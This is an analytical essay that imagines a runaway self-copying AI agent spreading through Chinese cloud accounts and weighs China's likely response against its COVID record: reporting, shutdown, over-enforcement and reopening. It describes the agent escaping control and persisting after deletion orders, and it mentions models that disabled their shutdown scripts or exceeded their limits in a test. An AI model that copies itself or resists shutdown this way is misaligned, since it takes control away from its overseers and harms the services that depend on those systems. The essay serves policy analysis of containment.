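Suppose an AI agent causes an emergency that nobody intended. A company in Hangzhou uses the agent, which runs on a Chinese developer's open-weight model, to manage its orders. At nine one morning, copies of the agent start to appear in other companies' cloud accounts. By the afternoon, clinics in several provinces cannot book patients and couriers cannot look up addresses.

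Such an agent resembles the coronavirus in some important ways. It spreads by copying itself. The first signs look like routine faults, and for a while nobody knows how far it has spread or what it will do next. An early delay can therefore do a lot of harm. Infections in Wuhan doubled about every 4.2 days, so they would have grown about 27-fold in the 20 days between the first official announcement and Zhong Nanshan's warning on television. If copies of the agent doubled every 4.2 hours, the same growth would take 20 hours.

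But an agent runs on computers that somebody owns and can switch off. It also leaves records, which could make it quicker to trace than a virus, which has to be traced by interviewing patients about where they had been. However, unlike a virus, which changes only by chance, an agent might react to attempts to stop it, as the models that disabled their shutdown scripts did.

### Discovery and reporting

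The commercial laboratories that found the coronavirus in December 2019 did not go public. Cloud providers measure how much computing their customers use, so a provider would probably notice a runaway AI agent within hours. But it would have more reason to stay silent than the laboratories had, because reporting the agent may mean admitting that its own security failed, whereas a laboratory that finds a new virus has done nothing wrong.

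Regulators might not know the agent existed. Angela Zhang points out that China's main rules on generative AI exclude systems that businesses use internally. She also cites Baidu's founder, Robin Li, who said in January 2024 that only about 40 of the 238 large language models introduced in China had official approval.

Because services had already failed, the rules on network incidents would apply, and the company would have only hours to report. Hospitals had similarly short deadlines in 2019, but internal reviews held up their reports. Likewise, a manager at a cloud company might prefer to call the first failures a technical fault and wait. At the invented rate of growth, an eight-hour wait would almost quadruple the number of copies. An engineer who warned friends in a chat group in the meantime would run much the same risk as Li Wenliang did.

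The public would find out sooner than in 2020, though. An infected person may feel well for days, but patients notice at once when a clinic cannot book them, just as people in Wuhan could see that the robotaxis had stopped. Local officials would find it hard to deny the breakdown, but they could still be vague about its cause, which other companies would need to know to protect themselves.

### Recognition in Beijing

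A confirmed case in Thailand alarmed leaders in Beijing in January 2020. In the hypothetical AI emergency, similar outside confirmation could come on the first day, from a foreign company that found the agent on its own servers.

Chinese officials might not believe an American report of a runaway Chinese agent, because it could look like an attack on a competitor. *China and the US now warn against each other's AI* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by July 2026 Beijing was calling Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a security back door, while committees of the US Congress were investigating American companies that used Chinese models. Thailand had no such rivalry with China, and its report concerned a traveller whom Thai doctors had examined.

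Officials would also look for an expert they trusted. In the pandemic they had Zhong Nanshan, who had made his reputation during SARS and had no product to protect. ChinaTalk's Lily points out that everyone who knows enough to brief the government on AI also has a stake in the AI race. An engineer from the company that developed the model might understand the problem best but also have the strongest reason to play it down.

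In 2020 health officials could also convey the danger by comparing the outbreak with SARS. No AI accident is remembered that way in China. Thorbecke reports that Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that worried American companies. She also notes that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, went beyond its limits during a security test, though one test is weak evidence of what a model would do in ordinary use.

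No single local government would be responsible for the crisis, as Wuhan's was for the outbreak. This could help, because no mayor would have a strong motive to hide a problem that began in another province. But nobody would have to connect a clinic's failure in Sichuan with a courier's in Guangdong, either. Sheehan believes that in 2023 or 2024 the leadership asked the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, to coordinate AI policy, although he is unsure how this works in practice. If so, an agency whose main concern is growth could be among the first to advise on whether to shut anything down.

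### The order to shut down

The pandemic record suggests that companies would obey the order quickly once it came. They would also be easier to command than the thousands of neighbourhood committees that enforced the lockdowns. A few large companies run the most popular chatbots, and they already turn off some functions together once a year. Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot disabled photo recognition during the national university entrance exam in June 2025 to prevent cheating (Ding, 2025, *Alibaba, Tencent freeze AI tools during high-stakes China exam*). ByteDance planned a similar restriction for 2026 (City News Service, 2026, *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao*).

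But the exam is on a known date, and the companies switch off one feature of their own products. In an emergency, officials would have to decide within hours which systems to stop. In 2020, the leadership took two days to set up its central group. In that time, copies that doubled every 4.2 hours could in theory multiply more than 2,000-fold, though they would probably run out of accounts to reach well before that.

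Chatham House observes that crises speed up the use of existing mechanisms but rarely create new ones. China's existing mechanisms mostly control what the public can access. In 2023, for example, the authorities told Tencent and Ant Group not to offer ChatGPT, and had Apple remove more than a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Such orders would do little about an AI agent that no longer needed its original owner or an app store.

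Suppose 1,000 copies are running when the order arrives, 900 of them with large Chinese cloud providers and 100 on private machines or foreign servers. The providers delete all 900 within an hour. If the other 100 keep doubling every 4.2 hours, there will be 1,000 again after about 14 hours. Officials could prevent this only by also blocking the route by which the agent spreads, which they would first need to understand. Omicron posed a similar problem in 2022, when a city could catch most infections and still lose control of the outbreak.

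The developer could not recall the model after publishing its weights. In ChinaTalk's first scenario, the company's staff can only wait and hope. The newsletter adds that a model with more than a trillion parameters would not run on a home computer, which would limit where copies could survive. Smaller models, however, would run in far more places.

Stopping a system can also do harm. The robotaxis blocked Wuhan's ring roads because they had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform and followed a safety rule to stop where they were, according to ifeng's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). Several cars behind them crashed. If officials suddenly cut off every account that might contain the agent, hospitals and power companies could lose working systems. People in Wuhan also died of other illnesses when the lockdown kept them from ordinary care.

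China could not shut down the copies abroad on its own. In 2020 it closed its borders, and other governments dealt with the virus in their own countries. A Chinese order would have no force over an American cloud company, so Beijing would have to ask for help and explain what had gone wrong. The new incident channel with Washington is meant for this, but officials might not use it. Thorbecke notes that Beijing declined a crisis-line call from the Pentagon during the dispute over a Chinese balloon in 2023.

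### Local over-enforcement

After a national order, each level of government would have the same reason as in 2022 to go further than Beijing asked. An official could lose his post for leaving a dangerous system running, while other people would bear most of the consequences of turning off harmless ones. Cities might ban AI agents altogether. Hospitals might remove scan-reading software that had no connection with the runaway agent. In *The A4 Movement*, Thornton (2023) argues that the excessive zeal of the COVID-19 years was predictable in a system that demanded absolute adherence to an increasingly infeasible task. Her article is about the pandemic protests, but a goal of "no copies left anywhere" would be the same kind of task.

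There are faint signs of this behaviour in AI already. The OpenClaw notices that Bloomberg described concerned office devices, but ThePrint's *China restricts govt use of OpenClaw AI apps over security concerns* reports that some employees could not install it on their personal phones either. Some employers may have made the order stricter, or the original notice may have covered phones. In July 2026 ByteDance's Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen were closing their customisable agents before new rules on human-like chatbots took effect, according to *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots*. The companies may have removed the whole feature because that was safer than working out which agents were still legal, or just because it was cheaper.

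The robotaxi freeze is evidence against over-enforcement, because cities left Baidu's competitors alone. Local governments have also spent heavily on AI and want the industry to succeed, so many would hesitate to shut it down. As with lockdowns, over-enforcement therefore depends on the priorities Beijing sets. Local officials might do too little if Beijing asked for both safety and growth, but they would probably do too much if containment were the only target.

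In an AI emergency, it would also be harder to tell who had gone too far. Under zero-COVID, residents knew when guards had locked their gate and could compare their rules with those in the next district. If a hospital turned off a diagnostic tool, few patients would know, and fewer would protest.

### Reopening

Officials would then have to decide when to let companies turn their systems back on. In 2020 they could wait for about two weeks without a reported case. That test would not work for an open-weight model, because a copy on a disconnected disk would not show up in any count and could start running months later. Officials might never be able to meet a requirement of zero copies. They would do better to use a measure of harm, such as a week without serious disruption, much as Foshan ended its chikungunya response while the virus was still spreading a little.

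Officials might avoid decisions they could be blamed for. In ChinaTalk's second scenario, officials keep extending the pre-release evaluation of a powerful model because none of them wants to answer for what happens afterwards. They approve it only when they see American models pulling further ahead. The scenario is fiction, but the same incentive to avoid blame kept cities closed in 2022.

A long, stubborn shutdown is probably the pandemic behaviour least likely to recur in an AI emergency, because rivalry with the United States would push China to reopen early. Zero-COVID involved no real equivalent of this pressure. The lockdowns also slowed growth, but through 2021 China's leaders could believe that they were doing better than their rivals by keeping the virus out. If China stopped its AI systems while the United States kept going, it would lose ground every week. That pressure could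 shorten a needless shutdown, but it could equally lead Beijing to reopen before anyone understood the fault. An early reopening would be especially likely if leaders felt that China was behind, since the Carnegie Endowment's history suggests that this is when they favour growth.

The robotaxis returned gradually and quietly. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reports that regulators were again allowing new permits by late July 2026. In early August, users in Wuhan noticed that they could call Baidu's cars again, but only in outlying districts with lighter traffic. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆* (2026) reports that people in one of these districts, Caidian, could place an order but waited a long time without getting a car.

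Reopening a few easy districts first was sensible, and far more careful than the exit from zero-COVID. The authorities also seem to have drawn a technical lesson. A draft national standard, completed in June, would require a driverless car to handle a lost connection safely without relying on remote staff, though work on it probably began before the cars stalled, since such standards take a long time to write. In April, Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish the findings of its investigation. Five months after the breakdown, Baidu had still not explained the cause or said what changes it had made.
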